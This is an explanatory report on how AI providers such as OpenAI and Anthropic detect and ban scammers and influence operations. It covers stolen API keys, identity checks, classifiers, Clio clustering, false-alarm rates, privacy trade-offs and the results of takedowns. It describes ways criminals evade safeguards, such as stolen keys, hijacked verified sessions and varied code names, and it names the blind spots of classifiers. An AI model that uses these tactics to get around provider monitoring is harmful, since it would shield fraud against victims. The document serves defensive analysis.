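Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group stole such keys from companies they had broken into. According to Anthropic, an attacker used one for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe another company and continue attacking a nonprofit. A separate hacker, who attacked European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his traffic with that of the keys' owners.

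No identity check at sign-up would have prevented this, because the keys were stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key may even attract less suspicion than a new account, because an established business is much less likely to be criminal. Stricter checks on new accounts also give thieves more reason to use existing ones.

Chat accounts have the same weakness. When a user logs in, the browser stores a token so that the user needn't log in again for every message. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes malware that copies these tokens from people's computers. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) reports that criminals resell access to hijacked accounts at a profit, so the thief and the scammer who uses the account may never have met.

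Criminals can also trick other people into passing identity checks for them. The group that wanted the unreleased Claude model lured people to imitation verification pages, where the victims completed a real check with their own documents. The group kept the documents and the verified session. A bank or AI company relying on the check would see a real person with a genuine passport.

Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire quickly, so a copied one soon stops working. That would probably have shortened the three weeks. It helps less while the thief still has access to the victim's systems, because he may be able to copy the next credential too.

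### Is there evidence that the checks work?

The organisations that opposed the cloud rule said there was no good evidence for it. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, pointed out in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the emergency was almost ten years old and that the public still knew little about the threat. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, called KYC costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS [rented computing infrastructure] at scale". Many of the businesses these groups speak for would have had to pay for the checks, and their comments are opinions rather than measurements. It was still fair to ask the government for evidence, because it was proposing the duty.

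Research on shell companies shows how identity checks can fail. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and wrote to thousands of firms that set up companies. International standards required these firms to identify their customers, but many offered their services without asking for proper documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in the United States. The experiment didn't test whether following the standards reduces crime. AI resellers might also neglect identity checks, because a reseller that earns money from every new customer has little reason to turn any away.

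Many countries require people to register SIM cards in their own names. But when people rent out their numbers, as on SMSBower, a stranger may open accounts with a number that is correctly registered to its owner.

Okta is much more optimistic about passkeys, login credentials tied to a person's device. It sells passkey technology, and argues that requiring a passkey at sign-up would make it unprofitable to create accounts in bulk. It says it has not yet seen passkeys in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be because passkeys deter fraudsters, or because few services require them and fraudsters haven't needed to use them.

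OpenAI and Anthropic could provide better evidence than any of this. They know how many accounts they banned before and after they introduced their checks, and how soon the same operators came back. Neither appears to have published the comparison.

### Costs for honest customers

Storing images of customers' passports and faces creates a risk that someone will steal them, and people can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, Persona holds the images, Anthropic can view them when it needs to, such as for an appeal, and neither uses them to train models. In an earlier version of the page, *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promised not to share the data with anyone else except in response to valid legal demands. These limits are reasonable, but a customer has to trust two companies to keep to them. When OpenAI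 introduced its check, a developer complained in a post on the company's forum, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, that biometric data might end up for sale if a partner went bankrupt.

Some honest people can't pass an identity check. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards as acceptable, but not student cards or employee badges. A refugee or a teenager may have none of the accepted documents. OpenAI's 90-day limit is also awkward for a freelancer who manages several small companies. Large companies can assign the paperwork to a compliance department, which a developer working alone doesn't have.

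The number of honest customers who lose their accounts depends on which accounts the provider checks. In the earlier invented example, a single warning sign flagged 400 criminal accounts and about 200,000 honest ones out of 10 million. Suppose the provider demands identity documents from all of them, and 2% of the honest customers can't or won't comply. About 4,000 honest people then lose their accounts, at least ten for every criminal who does. If the provider checks only the 144 accounts that show all three signs, it loses one or two honest customers but misses most of the criminals.

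Organised criminals can buy or borrow identities. The group that collected verified sessions also used automated tools to pass the identity checks of financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and saved the resulting accounts for later. Scam compounds hold hundreds of people whom they can force to take selfies for these checks. This tactic does not appear in any of the AI cases above, but a check that confirms a worker's face can't reveal who is controlling him.

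### Raising the price of a new account

Supporters of identity checks can accept most of this, because a check that criminals can get around may still help if it makes each replacement account more expensive.

Suppose a scam needs 20 working accounts at all times, and a new account costs $2 without an identity check and $40 with one. These figures are invented, although $40 is what a seller asked Okta's researchers for an account with an AI video company. The seller turned out to be a swindler, so that isn't a reliable market price. The scam's monthly cost for accounts then depends on how quickly the provider finds and bans each one.

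| | Each account lasts ten days | Each account lasts one day |
|---|---|---|
| **No identity check, $2 an account** | $120 | $1,200 |
| **Identity check, $40 an account** | $2,400 | $24,000 |

In the scam from the previous section, the AI model added $40,000 a month to the takings, so the organiser would still make money in all four cases. In a smaller scam where the model added only $1,000, the check would make the accounts too expensive even if they lasted ten days.

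Identity checks and bans multiply each other's effect. If the provider never banned anyone, the organiser would pay $800 once for 20 verified accounts and the check would add no further expense. If the provider banned all 20 accounts every day but anyone could open a new one for $2, the organiser would pay only $1,200 a month to replace them. A provider that checks passports carefully but rarely investigates its customers is therefore spending its money badly.

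A reseller weakens the effect by splitting the cost among customers. If 12 customers share a pool of 20 accounts, the highest cost in the table falls from $24,000 to $2,000 each. But any of the 12 can attract attention to the pool, and a ban interrupts them all.

The organiser may also switch to another model. If he can still take $90,000 a month with the substitute from the previous section, the original model is worth only $10,000 a month more to him, and he won't pay $24,000 for it. The provider loses a criminal customer, but the victims still lose $90,000 a month. One company's checks are most likely to drive a scammer away when another model would work almost as well for him.

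If every model provider checked its customers' identities, a criminal would have fewer ways to get access to a model, although he could still download an open-weight one. He could also buy a stolen API key, whose owner has already passed the check and may be billed for the criminal's use.

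## What can providers see in accounts that single requests hide?

A scammer who gets past an identity check with a false name still has to use the account, and that use can reveal the scam. Account-level detection means judging misuse from an account's whole history and its connections to other accounts, rather than from one request. A provider can do this without knowing who the customer really is.

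When a romance scammer uses a model to translate his messages, what the provider can learn about him depends on how many of his requests it examines together.

| Evidence | What the provider can see | What it still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| One request | "Did you sleep well?", for translation into Japanese | Who will receive it, and why |
| A conversation | The other person's replies, and perhaps a request for money | Whether the user is running the scam or checking a message he received |
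| An account's history | The same love story told to forty people | Colleagues who do other jobs from other accounts |
| A cluster of linked accounts | The size of the office and how it divides the work | Payments, and anything the office does without the model |
| Signals from other companies | Victims' complaints, advertisements, fake apps | The work of suppliers who share nothing |

A provider can usually tell scammers from the people they target by looking at an account's history. Someone worried about a message tends to ask about one suspicious stranger, while a scammer writes to dozens of people. But examining a history takes more time and money than examining a single request, and the provider has to have kept the history.

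### Classifiers

The cheapest tool to run is a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of a particular kind of misuse. It can check every request as it arrives and block the answer. Anthropic uses classifiers on its most capable models to stop requests for help with ransomware or mass data theft. They work best when the request itself is dangerous, and are less effective when it is harmless on its own, such as "Did you sleep well?"

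Classifiers also make odd mistakes. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compared flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's ratings of how concerning each conversation was, on a scale of 1 to 5. The two measures, averaged over groups of similar conversations, had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés contain many personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and they often missed sexually explicit text when the user only asked for a translation.

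Missed translations matter for scams like Date Bait, where the chat was sexually explicit and the staff relied on ChatGPT to translate. The classifiers in this test are two years old, and Anthropic has probably fixed these particular mistakes. The test also treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it could not reveal a mistake that Claude and the classifiers both made.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

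The same paper introduced Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns across very large numbers of conversations. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups descriptions with similar numbers. A model then titles and summarizes each group and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

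In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual roleplay, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares the meaning of requests, it can group ones that a search for identical wording would miss.

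Clio put 94% of nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by subject, but weaker evidence that it can find scammers, who have reason to make their requests look ordinary.

Clio would probably have put the Chinese dating studio's thousands of personas into one large group, but an honest companion app might have been in that group too. Clio can show that many accounts are doing the same thing, but someone still has to find out whether it is wrong. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, so a scam office with only three accounts might never form a group of its own. For these reasons, at least in 2024, Anthropic didn't ban accounts because of a Clio group alone.

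Human investigators do the remaining work. Their leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's web page about them, *Threat Intelligence*. They work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its classifiers. Unlike a classifier, an investigator can look up an app's advertisements or search for a name in the news.

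### Debts and fines in Poipet

Scam offices produce a lot of paperwork, which often reveals more than the messages they send to victims. In July 2026 OpenAI described a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely belonged to people in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, a city that news organisations have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

The network ran several kinds of scam at once. Some users posed as lovers and recommended investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or impersonated police officers and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. The network used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading screens. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but doesn't know how much money it took.

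Some users also ran the office with ChatGPT. Besides keeping the records of workers' debts and fines, they translated discussions of work permits, visa overstays and bonuses for recruiting new workers. Their job advertisements promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations mentioned what appeared to be detention and escape attempts, and discussed whether people whom traffickers had forced to run scams could be prosecuted.

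An honest employer might lend a worker money or ask how to renew a visa, but would have no use for a forged police notice. Once OpenAI had linked the accounts, the staff records also suggested that some of the people typing the messages may have been prisoners, which no message to a target could have revealed. OpenAI could not establish the circumstances of any particular worker.

That uncertainty makes it harder to decide how to respond. A ban cuts off the managers' access, but it also stops the provider from seeing people who may need help. OpenAI shared information about the network with the authorities and other companies, which seems at least as important here as closing the accounts.

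### Reports to the boss

Operators' use of AI for office work also exposed a covert influence campaign that hardly used AI for its public content. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, calls the campaign "Dark Clark". The operators were in Russia and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

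The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the reports described the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation that the operators seem to have controlled through an invented woman called "Mia Clark".

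The centre presented itself as a source of research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. It hired local people who, according to OpenAI, "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research. A classifier screening ChatGPT's output for propaganda, or a reader checking the centre's articles for signs of AI, would therefore have missed most of the campaign. A request to polish a progress report would look routine to anyone who had not read the report.

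In one report, the operators said that in May 2026 they had sent Peruvian schools a fake email from Lima's education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

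OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on its six-point scale, higher than any other it had disrupted. It also warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. Reports to a boss are good evidence of a team's aims but not of its results. The news stories confirm that an event took place and that a politician reacted, which is more support than most such claims have, but they don't by themselves prove that the email caused the event.

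The operators used AI for some fakes, including "leaked" documents and scripts for audio recordings, though NPR reports that these were a minority of the work. A few circulated widely enough to draw official denials. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

A provider can see much of a campaign to which it contributed very little. OpenAI learned about the false research centre, its staff and the trick on the schools because someone asked ChatGPT for help with memos. If ChatGPT had refused to write them, the campaign could have continued almost unchanged. The share of the campaign that appears in the model's logs is therefore a poor measure of the model's share of the harm.

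An Iranian campaign that OpenAI described at the same time, "Bogus Bylines", relied on the model much more. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish English articles about the US-Iran war and to write to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published under those names. An editor would have seen a pitch from one freelance journalist, while the provider could see that a single group of accounts was writing as all seven.

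The same habit appears in other cases. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to criticise the United States, and who had ChatGPT polish their work reports. Published cases like these may make organisers look more careless than they are, because a team that writes its reports without AI, or with a model on its own computer, is less likely to be caught.

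### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what misuse usually looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, which produced 13,873 observations. The most common use was writing malware, which appeared in 560 accounts (67.3%).

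They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage the user did or could have done. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so an account with working malware but no known victim would score zero. Adding them keeps such an account visible to a team deciding whom to investigate. It also means an account can score high even if nobody was harmed.

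Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, and treats this as evidence that AI is making attackers more dangerous. It points to changes in what attackers ask for. Requests to find valid accounts inside a network the attacker has already entered became 8.9% more common, while requests for help with phishing, a way of getting in, became 8.6% less common.

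Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose a third of all malicious users are at medium risk or above throughout the year, and Anthropic at first catches 10% of users at every risk level. If it then learns to catch about 25% of the riskier users and still catches 10% of the rest, the riskier users' share of banned accounts rises from 33% to about 56%, even though the users have not changed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the real increase came from better detection.

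The sample also contains only accounts that Anthropic both caught and could describe in detail, so it doesn't show how many malicious accounts the company missed or how often honest customers do the same things. Security consultants write attack code to test their clients' defences, and their accounts would show many of the same signs. To calculate a likelihood ratio, a provider needs to know how often those signs appear in malicious accounts and in honest ones, and a study of banned accounts covers only the malicious ones.

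Even so, the study gives a reason not to judge accounts by how many suspicious techniques they use. The median account used 16. A state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium scores, but got the maximum score of 100. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A provider can't see that from a list of techniques and has to look at how the requests follow from one another.

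### The false-alarm problem

Criminals are so rare among customers that even a detector far better than the warning signs in the earlier example mostly flags honest people. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them criminal, and its detector catches 90% of the criminal accounts and flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 criminal accounts and about 100,000 honest ones.

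| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 99,990,000 | 99,990 | 99,890,010 |

Only about one flag in twelve is correct, so if the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about eleven honest customers for each criminal.

Human review could prevent most of those mistakes, and its cost depends on how long each account takes. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 109,000 flagged accounts would keep about 15 people busy for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. But 15 minutes isn't long enough to understand a case like Poipet. At a full day each, the provider would need nearly 500 people for the year.

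Assessing linked accounts together is an easier way to reduce the false alarms. Suppose the criminals work in 500 groups of 20 accounts, and that honest accounts also come in groups of 20, such as the staff of a small company. The provider investigates a group only if the detector flags at least three of its members. Nearly every criminal group would qualify, because the detector flags 18 of its 20 accounts on average. If false alarms strike honest accounts at random, the chance of three or more in the same honest group is about one in 900,000, so only about six of the five million honest groups would qualify. The provider would investigate about 506 groups, 500 of them criminal.

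False alarms tend to cluster. If the detector reacts to romantic messages, it will flag all 20 accounts at an honest companion app. In the worst case, every false alarm belongs to a complete group like this. The detector still wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts, but these now make up 5,000 honest groups, ten times the number of criminal ones. Only one investigation in eleven would then find a criminal, hardly better than before. Linking accounts therefore helps most when the provider also has a different kind of evidence that an honest group wouldn't produce, such as staff records or forged documents.

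The rate of false alarms is unknown. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about ten times the 1.1 million that Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports for the second half of 2024. The 2026 total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so most of the people behind these accounts may not be criminals in any ordinary sense.

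Appeals provide a little more information. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, quotes Anthropic's figures for July to December 2025. The company banned 1.45 million accounts, received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans. The reversals were 3.3% of the appeals and 0.12% of the bans.

The campaign and the company could each cite these numbers in their support. The 0.12% can't be the full error rate, because more than 96% of the bans were never appealed. Some honest customers presumably gave up or opened another account. But a fraudster with thousands of disposable accounts wouldn't appeal either, so a ban without an appeal isn't evidence of a mistake. An independent check of a few thousand randomly chosen bans would give a much better estimate of the error rate, and Anthropic could afford it.

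### Leads from other companies

The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI hasn't published what the lead contained, but messaging companies can learn about scams from victims. A victim who realises that "Ella" doesn't exist can report the account that sent the messages, but has no way of knowing which AI model wrote them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic detection with user reports. User reports are a weak source for scams because the user is usually the scammer.

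A lead makes every other piece of evidence more valuable. Suppose a messaging company's information points to 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 are criminal. Banning them all would hit 900 honest customers, but running the provider's detector on them would flag about 90 criminals and one honest customer. About 99% of the flags would be correct, compared with one in twelve when the detector runs on all customers, because criminals are much more common on the list.

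Providers can also pass information to others, as when Anthropic warned the app stores and other AI companies about the Chinese dating studio. 凤凰网 explains that the studio had varied the internal names in its code so that automatic checks would not link its apps. Anthropic's list of the apps gave the stores the link that their own checks had missed.

Companies sometimes learn from each other's publications without any private exchange. In 2025 OpenAI realised that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same people as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted the year before. Security firms' reports can be just as useful. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, a connection that the account's requests could not have revealed.

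Anyone can check public reports, including journalists and companies too small to have partners. But criminals can also read them and learn how they were detected. Private notices avoid that problem, though outsiders can't judge whether the information was accurate or whether the recipient acted on it.

Commercial interests discourage both. Tamkin and colleagues note that competitors could use data about how customers use a model to identify those customers. A warning about one fraudulent app reveals little, but regular exchanges about suspicious customers would reveal more, and most of those customers would be honest. Rival companies that agreed on whom to refuse might also attract the attention of competition authorities.

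The law also limits what companies can share. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that store communications for the public to disclose the contents voluntarily, with exceptions that include protecting the company's own rights or property. The Act dates from 1986, and applying it to chatbots is not straightforward. European data protection law accepts fraud prevention as a possible reason for sharing personal data, but the company must still show that the sharing is necessary and proportionate. Lawyers will usually be more comfortable with a company sharing an app's name or a website address than a customer's conversations.

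Sharing also spreads mistakes. If the provider in the worked example sent all its flags to other companies, it would pass on the names of about 100,000 honest people, some of whom might then lose several services at once. Sharing only confirmed cases avoids this, but it leaves out harmless-looking facts that become suspicious only in combination. A reasonable compromise is to ask narrow questions about a particular app or website, such as whether it advertises its members as human. The answer could expose the dating studio without the question having to include any conversations.

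### Who else reads the conversations?

All of this requires a provider to store what its customers write and sometimes to let employees read it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. In the worked example, 9,999 of every 10,000 people whose histories the provider keeps have done nothing criminal.

Many users may not realise that anyone can read their chats. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and rate the model's replies. Some contractors saw whole conversations. They didn't see usernames, but they sometimes saw a summary of the user's earlier discussions, which could mention where the user lived. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

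OpenAI told 404 Media that it first runs the conversations through a program that removes personal information, and acknowledged that the program can miss some. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Cox makes clear that this work is separate from safety monitoring. A contractor who rates the warmth of a reply isn't looking for scammers, although OpenAI instructs reviewers to report possible safety concerns. The story therefore isn't fair evidence of how investigators behave, but it does show that a company that says it keeps conversations for safety may also use them for other purposes.

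Anthropic's answer to the privacy objection is that machines do most of the reading. In Clio's ordinary use, the model leaves private details out of its descriptions, the system discards groups with too few accounts, and a final check removes any summary that still identifies someone. In Anthropic's own test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. Outsiders have since begun to examine the system. *CLIOPATRA: Extracting Private Information from LLM Insights* (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) targets Clio's protections.

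These protections are weaker in scam detection because Anthropic turns some of them off. Investigators need results that lead to an account, so in safety investigations Clio keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and lets authorised staff trace the results to individual users. The remaining safeguard is a rule that only a small number of employees may see the results, and that they read conversations by hand only after something has raised suspicion. The rule is sensible, but customers have to trust the company to follow it.

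Governments can also ask for stored conversations. Anthropic explains that an American agency can ask it to preserve a user's data for 90 days, though disclosing the data requires a further legal step. The company may report the number of national security requests only as a range, which for 2024 was 0 to 99. That is small for a service with millions of users, but it could grow. A provider can't hand over a conversation it never stored.

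Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep the content of their requests. A hospital or law firm might want one to protect confidential information. The provider can still check each request as it passes through, but it can't review the account's history or compare it with other accounts'. Tamkin and colleagues exclude trusted organisations with such contracts from Clio, even when using it to look for abuse.

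This exception is reasonable if the provider has chosen these customers carefully, because criminals should be much rarer among them. It works less well when the customer passes access on to other people, as the partner services used by the life scientists did. A thief who stole a customer's key would also get the same privacy, and the provider might have little evidence of the theft except a sudden rise in the bill.

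## Where do published takedowns show that intervention works?

When a provider identifies a scam, it usually bans the accounts and may warn other companies. Such a ban is a takedown, which is any action that removes a supplier's service from a campaign. OpenAI and Anthropic have published reports of dozens of takedowns, with a lot of detail about how the criminals worked but very little about what happened afterwards. Researchers have measured what happens after takedowns much better for older crimes, especially spam and cyberattacks for hire.

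### "False Witness"

People who have just lost money to a scam make good targets for another one, because they are desperate to get the money back. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network, which it called "False Witness", that posed as lawyers who recover stolen money. OpenAI thought the operation very likely came from Cambodia.

The scammers invented at least six law firms and promoted them with ChatGPT text in online ads and social media posts. Anyone who looked the firms up would have found warning signs. There was no evidence that any state bar had licensed them, and some of their street addresses didn't seem to exist. Clients had to contact their lawyer through a messaging app. Some "attorneys" worked for several of the firms at once, and their profile pictures were apparently copied from social media or generated with AI.

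One website imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. Clicking "file a complaint" led to a fake Telegram account, so a victim trying to report a fraud could be defrauded again.

In their messages, the scammers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, which actually tries people for crimes such as genocide. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, but then required some victims to pay a 15% "service fee" before they would release the supposedly recovered funds. Others had to pay a consultation fee or a deposit to activate an account. The scammers asked for cryptocurrency and a screenshot as proof of payment.

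The scammers used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from victims, sometimes asking for "American English" or a lawyer's style. Some accounts also used it to make false attorney registrations, a membership card for the New York State Bar Association, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. OpenAI's ban left the scammers without a translator, at least until they found another one, but they could keep using the membership card image they had already saved.

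The scammers' messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms have warned the public about the scam, which is some independent support. The FBI issued its warning in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. OpenAI doesn't say when it banned the accounts or how it found them, so outsiders can't tell whether the ban or the warning came first, or which did more good.

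### Two networks that texted an investigator

In June 2025, OpenAI described "Wrong Number", a task scam network that sent job offers to apparently random British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The network offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok. Some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes, so the offer was over 500 times their price.

People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The first messages they received there were standard ones that OpenAI's models don't appear to have written. The network mostly used ChatGPT to translate later messages between Chinese and other languages, including Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. The scammers sent some recruits a small payment to build trust. They then asked for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, or told the recruit to buy cryptocurrency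 and send it to a "merchant".

Some recruits demanded refunds in the conversations OpenAI saw, and complaints appeared elsewhere online, so at least some people paid. Others defended the companies on social media. News reports suggest that schemes like these use part of new recruits' fees to pay existing members, which would explain why some people defended them. These payments also make the harm hard to count, because a member who is still receiving money won't report a loss and may be recruiting the next victim.

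OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) covers networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. The Nigerian network wanted to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media advertisements, and had ChatGPT check its drafts against the platform's rules. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places, and some people there asked it about the criminal penalties for online scams.

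One of the Cambodian networks staged WhatsApp conversations among fake investors, and an OpenAI investigator watched one of them. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers began generating messages claiming that a competitor had falsely reported them, and texted one to the investigator.

That excuse is among the few published examples of what scammers do just after a takedown. WhatsApp's ban had disrupted them enough that they needed a cover story, but they could still reach at least some of their targets. OpenAI says scam centres very often respond to a disruption by starting again with some changes, but it doesn't give a rate or say how long they take.

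### The cases compared

The table adds two cases to those already described. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network that approached men over 40, many in medical professions, by replying to their posts about golf. The other case is the return of "Stop News", the Russian influence campaign that divided its video scripts into short prompts.

| Case | Who noticed | What the ban interrupted | What other companies did | Known aftermath | Evidence of harm |
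|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf romance scam, 2025 | Not published | Translation and chat | Meta found related activity | Unknown | Chats mention payments of thousands of dollars |
| "Wrong Number", 2025 | An investigator who received a text | Translation, some job offers | Not published | Unknown | Refund demands, online complaints |
| Fake investor chats, 2025 | An investigator who received a text | Translation, text messages | WhatsApp banned the groups | Scammers blamed a competitor | None published |
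| "Stop News", 2024–2025 | Not published | Articles, images, video scripts | Meta also reported on it | It returned with fewer images | Views and followers |
| "Date Bait", 2026 | Not published | Chat, translation, office work | Not published | Unknown | Scammers' own figures |
| "False Witness", 2026 | Not published | Translation, forged documents | Not published | Unknown | Scammers' messages, public warnings |
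| Poipet network, 2026 | WhatsApp | Chat, forged documents, staff records | WhatsApp supplied the lead | Unknown | Scammers' messages |
| Chinese dating apps, 2026 | Not published | The personas' conversations | Received warnings; response not published | Unknown | Number of messages and users |
| Scam-compound accounts, 2026 | Journalists | Use of OpenAI's models in scams | Oracle worked with the police | Unknown | Payments to buyers of the software |
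| Malian surveillance platform, 2026 | Not published | Further development | Not published | It kept running | Number of phones it covers |

The aftermath is unknown in seven of the ten cases. In four cases, a lead came from outside the provider's own detection system: one from WhatsApp, one from a team of journalists, and two from scam networks that happened to text the wrong person. A scam that finds its victims through advertisements wouldn't expose itself through a stray text. OpenAI also saw conversations in the golf scam that had already failed because the target had recognised the fraud or told the scammer to go away, so a ban couldn't have prevented any loss in those conversations.

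### What does a ban interrupt?

The Malian case is the clearest example of a ban that came too late. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a system built for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer secret meetings. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the component that writes a dossier on any phone number no longer requires one.

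The system runs on the customer's own machines, using AI models installed there. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost access to the AI model he had used for engineering work, but the intelligence service kept everything he had already delivered. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban did not affect the deployed system.

An account ban achieved more when it came earlier. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The project was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. The builder may since have finished it with another model.

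A ban is therefore most useful while the criminals still need the model every day. The Chinese dating apps needed Claude for each message their personas sent, so a ban would have stopped the messages until the studio connected another model. It would not have removed the apps themselves, which Claude had helped to build. Most scams involve both continuing work and finished products, as "False Witness" did with its translations and its membership card.

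Banning the builder of finished software can still help, because the software needs repairs and new features. But the timing matters much more than it does for a scammer who uses a model for chat. If the provider bans the scammer a week late, the victims suffer roughly one more week of harm, whereas a week's delay in banning someone who is about to deliver a surveillance system may lose almost the entire benefit of the ban.

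When scammers use a model every day, the amount a ban saves victims depends on how long the scammers take to replace the model and how good the replacement is. The invented scam from earlier took $100,000 a month with its preferred model, $90,000 with a substitute and $60,000 with no model. Suppose a ban leaves it without a model for three days of a 30-day month. Victims save $4,000 during the gap (3/30 of $40,000) and $9,000 over the other 27 days because the substitute is worse (27/30 of $10,000), for a total of $13,000. They would save only $4,000 if the substitute were equally good, and nothing if the scam used a finished product that runs on the criminals' own computers.

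Announcements of bans rarely contain either of the facts needed for this calculation, and they can make a ban sound more complete than it was. Anthropic writes that its bans of weapons developers "shut down the whole operation", but it also has evidence that the group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. For that group, the bans shut down its use of Claude rather than the whole operation.

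### Operators who came back

OpenAI banned an Iranian influence operation, STORM-2035, in August 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again the following year. The original operation had published on X, Instagram and several websites. When it returned, OpenAI found its posts only on X, where a typical one had 150 to 350 views and no likes. The ban may have weakened the operation, or OpenAI may have found only one part of it, because the operators were keeping different parts of their work more separate.

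"Stop News" also came back after its takedown, which seems to have changed the operators' methods more than their aims. OpenAI noticed that the operation generated far fewer images than before, and the French agency VIGINUM saw the same change in the campaign's output. The campaign's main X account for Africa had only 172 followers in August 2025, though one video reached 63,300 views.

A marketing company in the Philippines ran "High Five", an operation that posted thousands of comments, mostly praising President Marcos. OpenAI believes the company tried several times to return after the first ban, but doesn't say whether any attempt succeeded. Companies can only report the returns they detect, and they are least likely to detect the most successful ones.

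### Rented cyberattacks

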